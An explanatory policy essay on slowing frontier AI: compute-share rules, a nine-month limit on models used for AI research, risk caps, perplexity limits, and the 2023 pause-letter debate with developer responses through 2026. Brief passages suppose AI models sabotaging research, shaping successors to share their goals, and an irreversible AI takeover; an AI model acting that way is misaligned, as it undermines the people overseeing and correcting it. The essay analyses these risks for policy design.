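A model's FLOP count doesn't include the help its developer got from other developers' models and methods. *Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used. In its August 2026 proposals for pacing in the United States, the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about four to eight months behind American ones. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because they rely heavily on distilling American models and adopting American methods. Those figures imply that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds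 of its usual speed without new American work to draw on.

AI systems also do a growing share of the research. METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI tools, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become faster, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute caused some of the speed-up.

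Tadepalli models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, doubling that rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour, human or AI. If compute also doubles, it takes only twice as much labour.

This disagreement affects what a regulator should limit. If AI tools can speed up research almost regardless of compute, no limit on chips will slow research much. If Tadepalli is right, a limit still works, but it has to cover experiments as well as the final training run.

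A regulator could also measure the result of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a FLOP count, such a limit would take better pretraining methods into account.

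Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, such as training on data chosen to worsen the score. The limit also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and they think later training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI that can take over AI research.

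### Rules on how companies use their compute

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people call for pacing without knowing what it would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project had tried to explain this in August, prompted by an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. The project's August proposals are for the United States acting alone, while its larger plan, which Axios' *First look* reported in July, was an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

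The group offers the government four options, starting with a temporary pause, followed by either minimum shares of compute or a rule on which models may do research, and eventually a maximum level of risk. Auditors would check how companies use their chips, which models they use for research and how dangerous their work is. None of the options requires counting the FLOP in each training run.

### A temporary pause

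The pause would stop companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use their chips only to run finished models (*inference*) for outside customers, and to leave any other chips idle.

A ban on all training is stricter than the pause the Future of Life Institute (FLI) requested, because it also stops small training runs and experiments. It is also easier to check, because any training would break the rule. Auditors would not have to measure runs or decide whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4.

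Companies could generate training data in advance and use it once the pause ended. Their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Still, less unused progress would build up than under a halt that covered only large runs.

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could impose such a pause on its own companies with almost no preparation. A pause between countries that don't trust each other would be much harder to verify at short notice, and each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

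### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second option would let development continue with less compute. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check these shares.

The group would forbid two ways a company could get around the customer share. A company could hire another firm to generate training data with the company's own models and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations.

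Separating safety research from other research is harder, because many projects do both. The group would make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the results less useful. The proposal therefore starts with a share of about 5% and raises it only if the work seems to improve safety more than capabilities.

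In November Dean and Larsen, two of the group's members, described the checks in detail. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

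Where the safety compute comes from also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capabilities research alone. Compared with full-speed development, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research. They depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research reduces danger, but they suggest that the safety share could reduce the risk substantially without any delay.

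Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities research still lets research compute grow as a company's total compute grows. In a made-up example from Dean and Larsen, a company with no restrictions spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 5% would reduce research compute nearly 13-fold. If the company's total compute then grew by 0.5 OOM a year, research compute would return to its old level after about 2.2 years and keep growing at the old rate. The option resembles a growth cap because companies keep making progress at a slower pace, but a constant share affects research compute more like a long pause, with a fixed setback and no lasting change in the growth rate.

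### Older models for AI research

Under the third option, companies could train models of any size, but a model could do or assist with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. They would also have to check that companies weren't using a competitor's newer model, or work that their own newer model had done for an outside customer. One reader of the AI Futures Project post raised a more basic problem, that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers keep adjusting models after the main run. They might declare training finished early and call later changes minor, so a regulator would need a rule about how much further training makes a model new.

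This option would slow development continuously, as a cap on compute growth would, though it is neither a cap on compute nor a pause. The delay depends on how much new models help with research. Companies lose little by using old models if new ones help little, but nine months is a severe handicap if each generation greatly speeds up work on the next. The group thinks this might appeal to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because they would expect the rule to cause almost no delay.

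### How much delay the models project

The group compared the second and third options using its AI Futures Model, which simulates how quickly AI takes over AI research. The group assumed the rules began once AI had fully automated coding. For the shares of 70% and 25%, it also assumed safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Under these assumptions, the nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares did at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher levels.

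Members of the group have since published estimates for several similar measures. In the blog version of their November proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate the effect of capping the share of compute used for capabilities research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results for a delay to a single pretraining run and for the shorter waiting periods that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed.

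| Measure | Main assumptions | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year until AI research rapidly accelerates itself |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before new models can help with AI research | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
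| Wait of 14 days | Stays in place throughout this period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The last row is closest to a pause on training alone. Six weeks without the run delays progress by only two or three days, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but even twice the delay would be less than a week. The result applies to one company's run when AI already does much of the research, so it doesn't show that FLI's pause would have been equally weak in 2023. It does suggest that a similar pause today would have to cover experiments as well.

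All these figures are uncertain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model depends on an assumption about how much effective compute will fully automate coding. They used to infer this from the length of the coding tasks AI could complete, but no one knew what length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers. This is more direct but still requires a guess about how long the trend will continue.

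### A constant share slows progress at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project objects to fixed shares of compute because most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak. The group cares most about slowing the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI systems could make better use of the time by helping with safety research.

Suppose a rule makes all progress five times slower. An early stage that would have taken ten months now takes fifty, adding forty months. If AI-driven research would have completed a later, more dangerous stage in one month, that stage now takes five, so the rule adds only four months.

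The group makes the same criticism of the nine-month rule, although in its own model that rule slows the later stages more than fixed shares would. A constant-rate growth cap has a similar weakness. If AI researchers could make a large advance in a few weeks with the chips they already had, a yearly limit on the largest training run would hardly delay it.

Officials could respond by tightening the shares as measured capabilities rose. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also proposes a tax on deploying models above a certain capability level. Unlike a simple compute limit, both measures would need reliable tests of capability.

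### A maximum level of risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option deals with the timing problem by limiting danger directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company might have to keep its estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. The group called this its best guess at the ideal system but said it would need more time to prepare.

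Under a risk limit, a company with a convincing case that its next model was safe could go ahead at full speed, while one that had caught its models trying to sabotage research might have to pause. The limit would also give companies a reason to take measures other than delay, such as withdrawing a suspect model or choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

The 1% comes from the group's hypothetical example, in which AI at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In the example, the risk limit could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China take the lead. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly 1% a month for each.

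The arithmetic holds only if the period stays short. If three companies each carry an independent risk of 1% a month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months, slightly less time than the period would take at full speed. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to average under 0.6% a month to keep the total within 40%. A 40% risk is also very high to accept. The group contrasts its monthly limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

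Assessors would have far less evidence than aviation regulators do. They would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, using systems that change every few months, while companies pressed them for lower numbers. A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute rule that applied equally to everyone. By December, Lifland preferred limits on research compute and doubted that anyone could avoid disputed judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment.

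All four options rely on auditors, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors may also lose access. Readers of the AI Futures Project post noted that METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company agreed to it. Anthropic could narrow that access if an audit threatened to hold up training. One reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry that banks can't easily refuse.

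## What did critics say against a pause, and does it also count against a growth cap?

Some critics of the Future of Life Institute's letter doubted that anyone should slow AI down, or that slower training would help with the problems they cared about. Others agreed that AI was dangerous but thought a six-month pause was the wrong remedy. Few considered audits or chip counts. Hardly any discussed a yearly limit on growth, so we have to work out whether their arguments apply to one.

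### Harms from AI already in use

FLI's letter cited research including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through the research institute DAIR, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

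PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes critics on the harms that concerned them. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They thought FLI had drawn attention away from these harms by talking about imagined "powerful digital minds".

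Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), on their blog AI Snake Oil. They took three risks from the letter and set a present-day version beside each:

- **Misinformation:** Propaganda is easy to write but hard to spread, so they worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41.
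- **Work:** Companies were using artists' work without paying for it, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour.
- **Safety:** Hackers could trick AI assistants into revealing personal data, and existing models were already vulnerable.

A pause on training larger models would fix none of this. FLI's defenders can answer that the letter also called for watermarking, audits and liability. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the Stochastic Parrots authors agreed with several of FLI's recommendations and had proposed some of them in 2021. But governments could adopt those measures without a pause, so this answer supports the letter's other proposals more than the pause itself.

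Narayanan and Kapoor also said that fears about the far future had diverted resources from present problems. They gave no evidence of how much had been diverted, and governments can work on both present and future problems.

A growth cap would do no more for artists or underpaid workers than a pause would. The Stochastic Parrots authors also wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". This complaint fits a cap better than a pause, because a cap sets how fast to run, and a law containing one would treat larger models every year as normal.

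A defender of the cap could cite the 2021 paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Slower growth in model size would save some energy and data. But the saving might be small, because a limit on each model, such as Nardo's, lets a company use the same energy on many models below the limit.

### Can anyone contain a technology this cheap?

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that FLI was treating AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning. Language models cost far less to develop than either, the price was falling, and the knowledge needed to build them was already widespread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 laptop and had abilities comparable to GPT-3's. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules written for each use, such as search or medicine. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), their later work treats AI as a "normal" technology like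 electricity.

The laptop example shows that nobody could control access to GPT-3's abilities within three years of its release. It doesn't show the same for a successor to GPT-4, which only a few companies could train in 2023. The objection is considerably stronger against a growth cap, which has to last for years instead of six months, because smaller developers may learn in that time to match the forbidden models with less compute.

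Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that new capabilities now came mainly from connecting models to other software, not from making models larger. This was premature, but developers have since come to rely more on post-training and on extra computation when a model is used. Changes in where progress comes from are a bigger problem for a cap meant to run until 2050 than for a six-month pause, because someone would have to keep revising what the cap measures.

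### Should governments regulate research or only products?

Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the letter in an online conversation in April 2023. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called a delay to research "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for the region's intellectual decline. Ng said that a model better than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, and that a pause would delay those benefits.

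LeCun and Ng both thought human-level AI was decades away. LeCun said nobody could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist, and Ng did not see how a short pause would help on a fifty-year journey. Ng's newsletter piece *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) added that a pause was unworkable unless governments imposed it, which would be even worse for competition and innovation. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) reported that Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause.

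LeCun accepted regulation of products. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product while research continued. Ng rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research because governments could order companies to switch off their servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus.

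LeCun's distinction supports his case less than it seems to, because he also described OpenAI's work on its GPT models as product development, not research. If he was right, a pause on GPT-4's successors would mostly have stopped product development. He could still argue that regulators should wait for evidence of harm. Waiting makes sense when a trial can reveal the harm and the company can undo it, but it works badly if someone steals the model before the trial or if the model does damage while its developer is using it internally. Ng's off switch also doesn't help with models people have downloaded, like the one on Narayanan and Kapoor's laptop.

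The claim that AI is on a fifty-year journey has held up less well. OpenAI welcomed people to the "AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and members of the AI Futures Project expect companies to value AI more than all their human software engineers at some point between 2027 and 2030. If the journey takes four years instead of fifty, a six-month pause is an eighth of it rather than 1%.

Ng's complaint that the delay is too short to matter would not apply to a growth cap. A cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year delays a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 by about six years. That longer delay would make his worry about lost benefits more serious. How serious depends on algorithmic progress, since fast improvements in method could shrink the delay in capability to a month or two. People would then lose little, but society would also gain little time to prepare.

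### Would a limit at GPT-4's level help OpenAI's rivals?

Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies, including many that employed the letter's signatories, time to catch up. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, was more sympathetic to the letter in *Is it time for a pause?* (2023) but shared the concern. She thought OpenAI might be the only laboratory in a position to obey or disobey, and that the others could use the six months to rush out models of GPT-4's size. In her view, OpenAI would then feel more pressure to get ahead again and might train an even larger model than it had planned.

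The researcher Matthew Barnett extended this argument in a Twitter thread that Piper's readers summarised. He thought one clear leader was safer than several companies in a close race, because the leader could slow down when its systems became dangerous without losing its lead. He thought shrinking OpenAI's lead would tempt it to cut corners on safety.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, denied that the letter was meant to hinder OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that OpenAI could have spent the six months collecting data, improving its methods and fine-tuning GPT-4, then trained a better GPT-5 than it would have in March. He thought OpenAI would have kept nearly all of whatever lead it had, and he doubted that its lead in consumer products was the one that mattered.

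Critics may also have been wrong about which company a pause would hurt most. It could have disrupted Google's plans more than OpenAI's, because Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the one model that a pause would very probably have affected.

A growth cap starting from GPT-4 would do much more than a six-month pause to close the gap. A developer with an eighth of GPT-4's compute is 0.9 orders of magnitude (OOM) behind. If its compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, it makes up 0.25 OOM during the pause, a little over a quarter of the gap. Under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, it gains 0.3 OOM on the leader each year and catches up in three years. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.7 OOM a year, it catches up in less than two. From then on, every company that can afford it trains at the same limit.

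If Barnett is right about the value of a clear leader, this is a serious drawback of the cap. It matters less if inspectors can enforce the limit, since companies could no longer race by training larger models. They could still race to develop better methods, and might take less care in doing so. Nardo's lower baseline would have had the opposite effect, preserving OpenAI's lead until 2029 and giving its rivals a different reason to object.

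### The debate of September 2023

The most organised exchange took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The announcement, *Debate series* (2023), listed researchers connected to Epoch AI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), all taking part as individuals.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, made the broadest case against a pause. Belrose thought a global pause that achieved its advocates' aims was unlikely ever to happen. She also thought that if it did happen, the worldwide institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

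Belrose also expected a pause to harm research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She thought researchers without powerful models to experiment on had already spread several misleading ideas, and that a pause would bring another "winter" in which plausible but false theories became orthodoxy.

Piper had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in April. She called the period after GPT-4's release a golden age for alignment research, because researchers finally had models capable enough for useful experiments, and she expected five years of work on them to produce a lot of progress. Both views can be partly right. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which was far better than what they had before, but after several years they might have learned most of what they could from it about more capable systems.

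A growth cap largely avoids this problem, because researchers get somewhat stronger models every year and more time with each. In this respect it is better than a long pause or unrestricted growth.

Belrose's opponents disagreed about what kind of pause to defend. Some called a national pause a stop-gap until countries could agree on stronger rules. Belrose replied that they could not assume the stop-gap would lead to a global agreement, and had to consider whether it would be worse than nothing if it didn't. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) wanted a pause on large training runs to come through a multilateral agreement from the start. One reader of Belrose's essay thought the question depended entirely on whether other countries would join. Governments rarely pause ordinary technologies, but the same reader rejected that comparison because most of those technologies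 carry almost no risk of catastrophe.

A national growth cap, like a national pause, could let other countries overtake the one that adopts it. A cap may be a little easier to sustain, since companies at the limit can keep growing and have less reason to move abroad. But it needs to last much longer, which gives other countries more time to overtake.

### A halt with a falling ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Mowshowitz reported that Yudkowsky called it a step in the right direction and was glad others were signing, but considered six months woefully insufficient. Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, shared his view but signed anyway.

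In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force as a last resort. He expected that, under present conditions, everyone would die if anyone built an AI much more intelligent than people, and that researchers would need decades to learn how to prevent this.

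Yudkowsky also proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time to offset improvements in training methods. If methods became twice as efficient every year, the ceiling would have to halve every year to keep effective compute constant. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year on raw compute growth would instead let the limit rise by 58% a year, and better methods would increase effective compute further.

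On Yudkowsky's premises, a growth cap fails because it would eventually let developers build a dangerous system whether or not they knew how to make it safe. Suppose the danger begins at 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and developers would reach that level in fifteen years under the cap instead of six. The extra nine years would be enough if researchers needed ten years in all to learn how to make such a system safe, but not if they needed thirty.

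The best answer to Yudkowsky is to dispute his confidence that AI will cause catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but far from certain has to weigh it against the benefits of AI and the dangers of enforcement, and may reasonably choose slower growth. They could also tighten the cap if evidence of danger increased.

Belrose's fear of tyranny applies with particular force to a falling ceiling, because the number of people inspectors must watch depends on how much it costs to break the limit. Suppose a training run at the limit costs $100 million today, and a dollar spent on AI chips continues to buy 49% more performance each year:

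| Limit on raw compute | Cost of a run at the limit after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | $136 million | $185 million |
| Fixed ceiling | $14 million | $1.9 million |
| Ceiling that halves every year | $430,000 | $1,800 |

After ten years, only large organisations could break the growth cap, but almost anyone with the skill could break the falling ceiling for the price of a good laptop. This calculation depends on chips continuing to get cheaper, so a government that also restricted chip production could keep the cost higher and have fewer people to monitor.

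The cap needs less surveillance because it permits larger training runs. If methods keep improving, a run that costs $185 million after ten years of the cap would produce a far more powerful model than the $1,800 run would.

### Christiano's comparison of a pause with slower growth

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, compared them with a pause in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause at once until developers were better prepared. He also thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including a moratorium on making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly more than the policies he was promoting.

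He did not campaign for a pause, because the world was not united around that goal. He expected a pause to have other significant downsides and thought governments were unlikely to impose one without much clearer evidence of serious risk. He considered the current risk low enough for companies to continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to danger.

Christiano thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no limit on new hardware, would have "more ambiguous impacts". Developers might later use the extra chips to catch up faster, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

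He then suggested what governments should already be doing if they shared his view of the risk. They might require better protective measures, some of which could take a long time to develop, before anyone trained a larger model. Or they might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grows, "to provide a smoother ramp for society to adapt to AI" and reduce the chance of surprises.

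Christiano's single sentence is the clearest endorsement of a growth limit by any of the letter's prominent critics or sympathisers discussed here. His limit was on effective compute, so he included better methods, as Nardo had. He gave no rate, and he offered the limit as one example of a sensible domestic policy.

His two worries about a Western pause also apply to a Western growth cap, though he did not discuss one. Unused chips would still accumulate if companies bought them faster than the cap let them use them for training, and some developers might still leave. Both effects would start more gradually than under a pause, because a cap allows some growth from the first day, but over ten years they could become larger than those of a six-month pause.

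Piper wanted something similar. In her ideal world, developers would make models slightly bigger, pause to test them, and repeat this until they reached transformative AI. She would slow down now and "then later slow down even more". A cap that rises by 58% every year would slow growth now but wouldn't slow it further later.

### Should danger trigger the pause?

Supporters of a *conditional pause* want developers to stop when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, not when it reaches a certain size. A test might check whether a model can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how developers could stop together once one of them discovers a model with dangerous abilities.

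The case for pausing later is that researchers would spend the pause studying more capable models, which should teach them more about dangerous ones. Clear evidence of danger would also make governments and companies more willing to stop, perhaps for longer. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, even if they see no reason to stop at GPT-4.

Much depends on how well tests can identify unsafe systems. Christiano estimated that very good responsible scaling policies could cut the risk roughly tenfold, but he explained in the comments that he was imagining international regulation and, if alignment proved very hard, a much longer pause. One commenter doubted that developers could reliably tell safe systems from unsafe ones even after years of work. Christiano answered that they needed only a consistent standard that flagged more than 90% of unsafe systems. The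 commenter thought 90% was too low and that a stricter standard would require a longer pause.

The commenter also forecast that a strong international treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, but noted in March 2026 that they no longer agreed with that forecast.

FLI argued, in a comment very probably written by Anthony Aguirre, that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they resume. This reverses the burden of proof, so a developer whose tests are inconclusive stays paused under FLI's rule but continues under a conditional pause. FLI's rule is safer when tests are poor, but it can also become a permanent ban by accident. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, saw this danger in its demand for confidence that a system's effects would be positive. He doubted that any new technology with broad social effects could meet that standard.

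A growth cap lets developers train larger models only on a fixed schedule, whether the last model was alarming or harmless. The main complaint against an unconditional pause therefore also applies to a growth cap used on its own.

A growth cap would combine well with tests, however. A commenter on Christiano's post wanted to see someone explore the criticism that developers might shoot past a danger level if they tested only after each fourfold increase in effective compute. That increase takes six months at 1.2 OOM a year, but would take three years if effective compute were capped at 0.2 OOM a year. Evaluators would have far longer to examine each generation and prepare for the next, and a bad result could still trigger a pause.

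### Why so few people criticised growth caps

Critics said little about growth caps in 2023, more likely because the idea was obscure than because they accepted it. Bender went through the letter line by line on social media. She quoted the passage with OpenAI's suggestion of a growth limit, objected to the hype in the questions before it, and moved on to the pause. Mowshowitz reprinted the whole letter and gave separate headings to the pause, the safety protocols, the burden of proof and the proposed regulators, but none to the growth limit.

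FLI gave critics little reason to discuss a limit on compute growth, since its letter quoted the limit only to introduce its demand for a pause. Nardo's readers did examine a specific cap, and in the comments under a single post they questioned its baseline, its fixed rate and how anyone would enforce it.

Some safety researchers and writers sympathetic to the letter's aims, such as Christiano and Piper, would have welcomed slower growth. The letter's other opponents probably would not have. Ng's complaint about practicality applied to slowing down as well as to a complete halt. He told LeCun that the idea of "asking AI labs to slow down" did not seem practical, and a growth cap would slow them down for years.

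## How did AI developers respond to the two ideas, from 2023 to 2026?

No leading AI company agreed to pause in 2023, and none specified a numerical limit on compute growth. On one Saturday in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development, but none of them adopted either 2023 proposal as written. Their plans concern how capable models become and what companies do with them, and hardly mention the growth of training compute.

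### OpenAI's answer to the letter

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the letter in mid-April 2023, speaking by video at an MIT event. He said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He agreed that developers should become more careful as models improved, and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He also complained that FLI had ignored the safety problems with what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

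The complaint about nuance was fair, because FLI had given no threshold. But Altman did not give one either, or say which training runs or abilities would justify a pause.

Sam Altman was more specific at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He said OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, but he thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. He preferred audits, attacks on models by hired testers, and safety standards that a developer would have to meet before training. He also asked what would happen after the six months, and whether everyone would then pause for another six.

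Together, these statements cover nearly all of the six months FLI asked for. OpenAI could apparently have promised not to train GPT-5 until late September with almost no change to its own plans. Such a promise might have mattered to Google, which was training a model larger than GPT-4. OpenAI still had reasons to refuse, because FLI's wording might have covered improved versions of GPT-4, and accepting one pause would have made it harder to refuse the next. In November, Altman told the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 had begun.

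### What the other developers said in 2023

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. FLI had asked for government action if the labs failed to agree on a pause, so Pichai was mainly rejecting the voluntary pause. Google meanwhile merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in April and announced in May that Gemini was in training. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, did not sign the letter, though three of his scientists did.

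Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was building GPT-4 into its products. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, told Fortune in May that he would rather see more and even faster research than a six-month pause. At Meta, Yann LeCun rejected both the letter's premise and the proposed pause, and in July the company released the Llama 2 models for anyone to download.

Anthropic's leaders did not sign the letter either. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company expected training to take about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A pause defined by GPT-4's compute would therefore have let Anthropic build a model it expected to be far more powerful than GPT-4. In September 2023 the company adopted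 its responsible scaling policy, which committed it to halt under certain conditions but did not set a date for halting or a limit on the growth rate of compute.

Elon Musk signed the letter while starting a competing AI company, X.AI, which he had incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. When he announced the company publicly in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would build his own. That position is coherent, because a person can want everyone to stop without wanting to be the only one who does, but it also shows that signing the letter committed people to little.

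At the end of May, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They had publicly agreed with FLI about the danger within ten weeks of the letter, but the statement contained no request that they do anything differently.

### Why support a later limit but refuse a halt?

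In February 2023, OpenAI suggested that limiting compute growth might become important "at some point", but a month later it declined to pause. Its February post may explain why. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to reach artificial general intelligence soon but have AI improve slowly from then on. If developers build powerful systems while chips are scarce, they have no stock of unused chips with which to scale up suddenly, whereas waiting would let one build up. On this view, an early pause would make AI improve faster during the dangerous period, while a limit on compute growth imposed during that period would slow it down.

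The argument is consistent, but it is stronger against a long pause than against the six-month pause FLI requested, which would have created only a small overhang.

Scott Alexander's comparison with an oil company expresses the unsympathetic reading, that a company can promise to be careful later without giving up anything now. The journalist Garrison Lovely found stronger evidence for that reading in February 2024, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of chips. Lovely pointed out that this plan undercut OpenAI's own safety argument, because a company that relies on a chip shortage to keep progress gradual should not be trying to end the shortage.

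Altman's defenders could argue that no overhang builds up if OpenAI uses new chips as soon as they arrive. But training compute would then grow faster, and OpenAI had said the leading developers might need to limit that growth. The chip plan is hard to reconcile with any serious intention to limit it soon.

Some companies also trained models with far more compute than GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimates, Musk's company used about 24 times GPT-4's compute for Grok 4 in 2025. OpenAI used nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, if the New York Times figure is right. Anthropic had not agreed to a limit either, but most of its 2026 models needed much less compute because its methods had improved.

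### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories said the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

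"Pacing the Frontier" calls for developing the tools to slow AI first and deciding later whether to use them. The FLI letter had asked for a pause first, with institutions to be built during it. Mowshowitz stresses that signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did not have to believe that it was time to slow down, or agree on how dangerous AI is.

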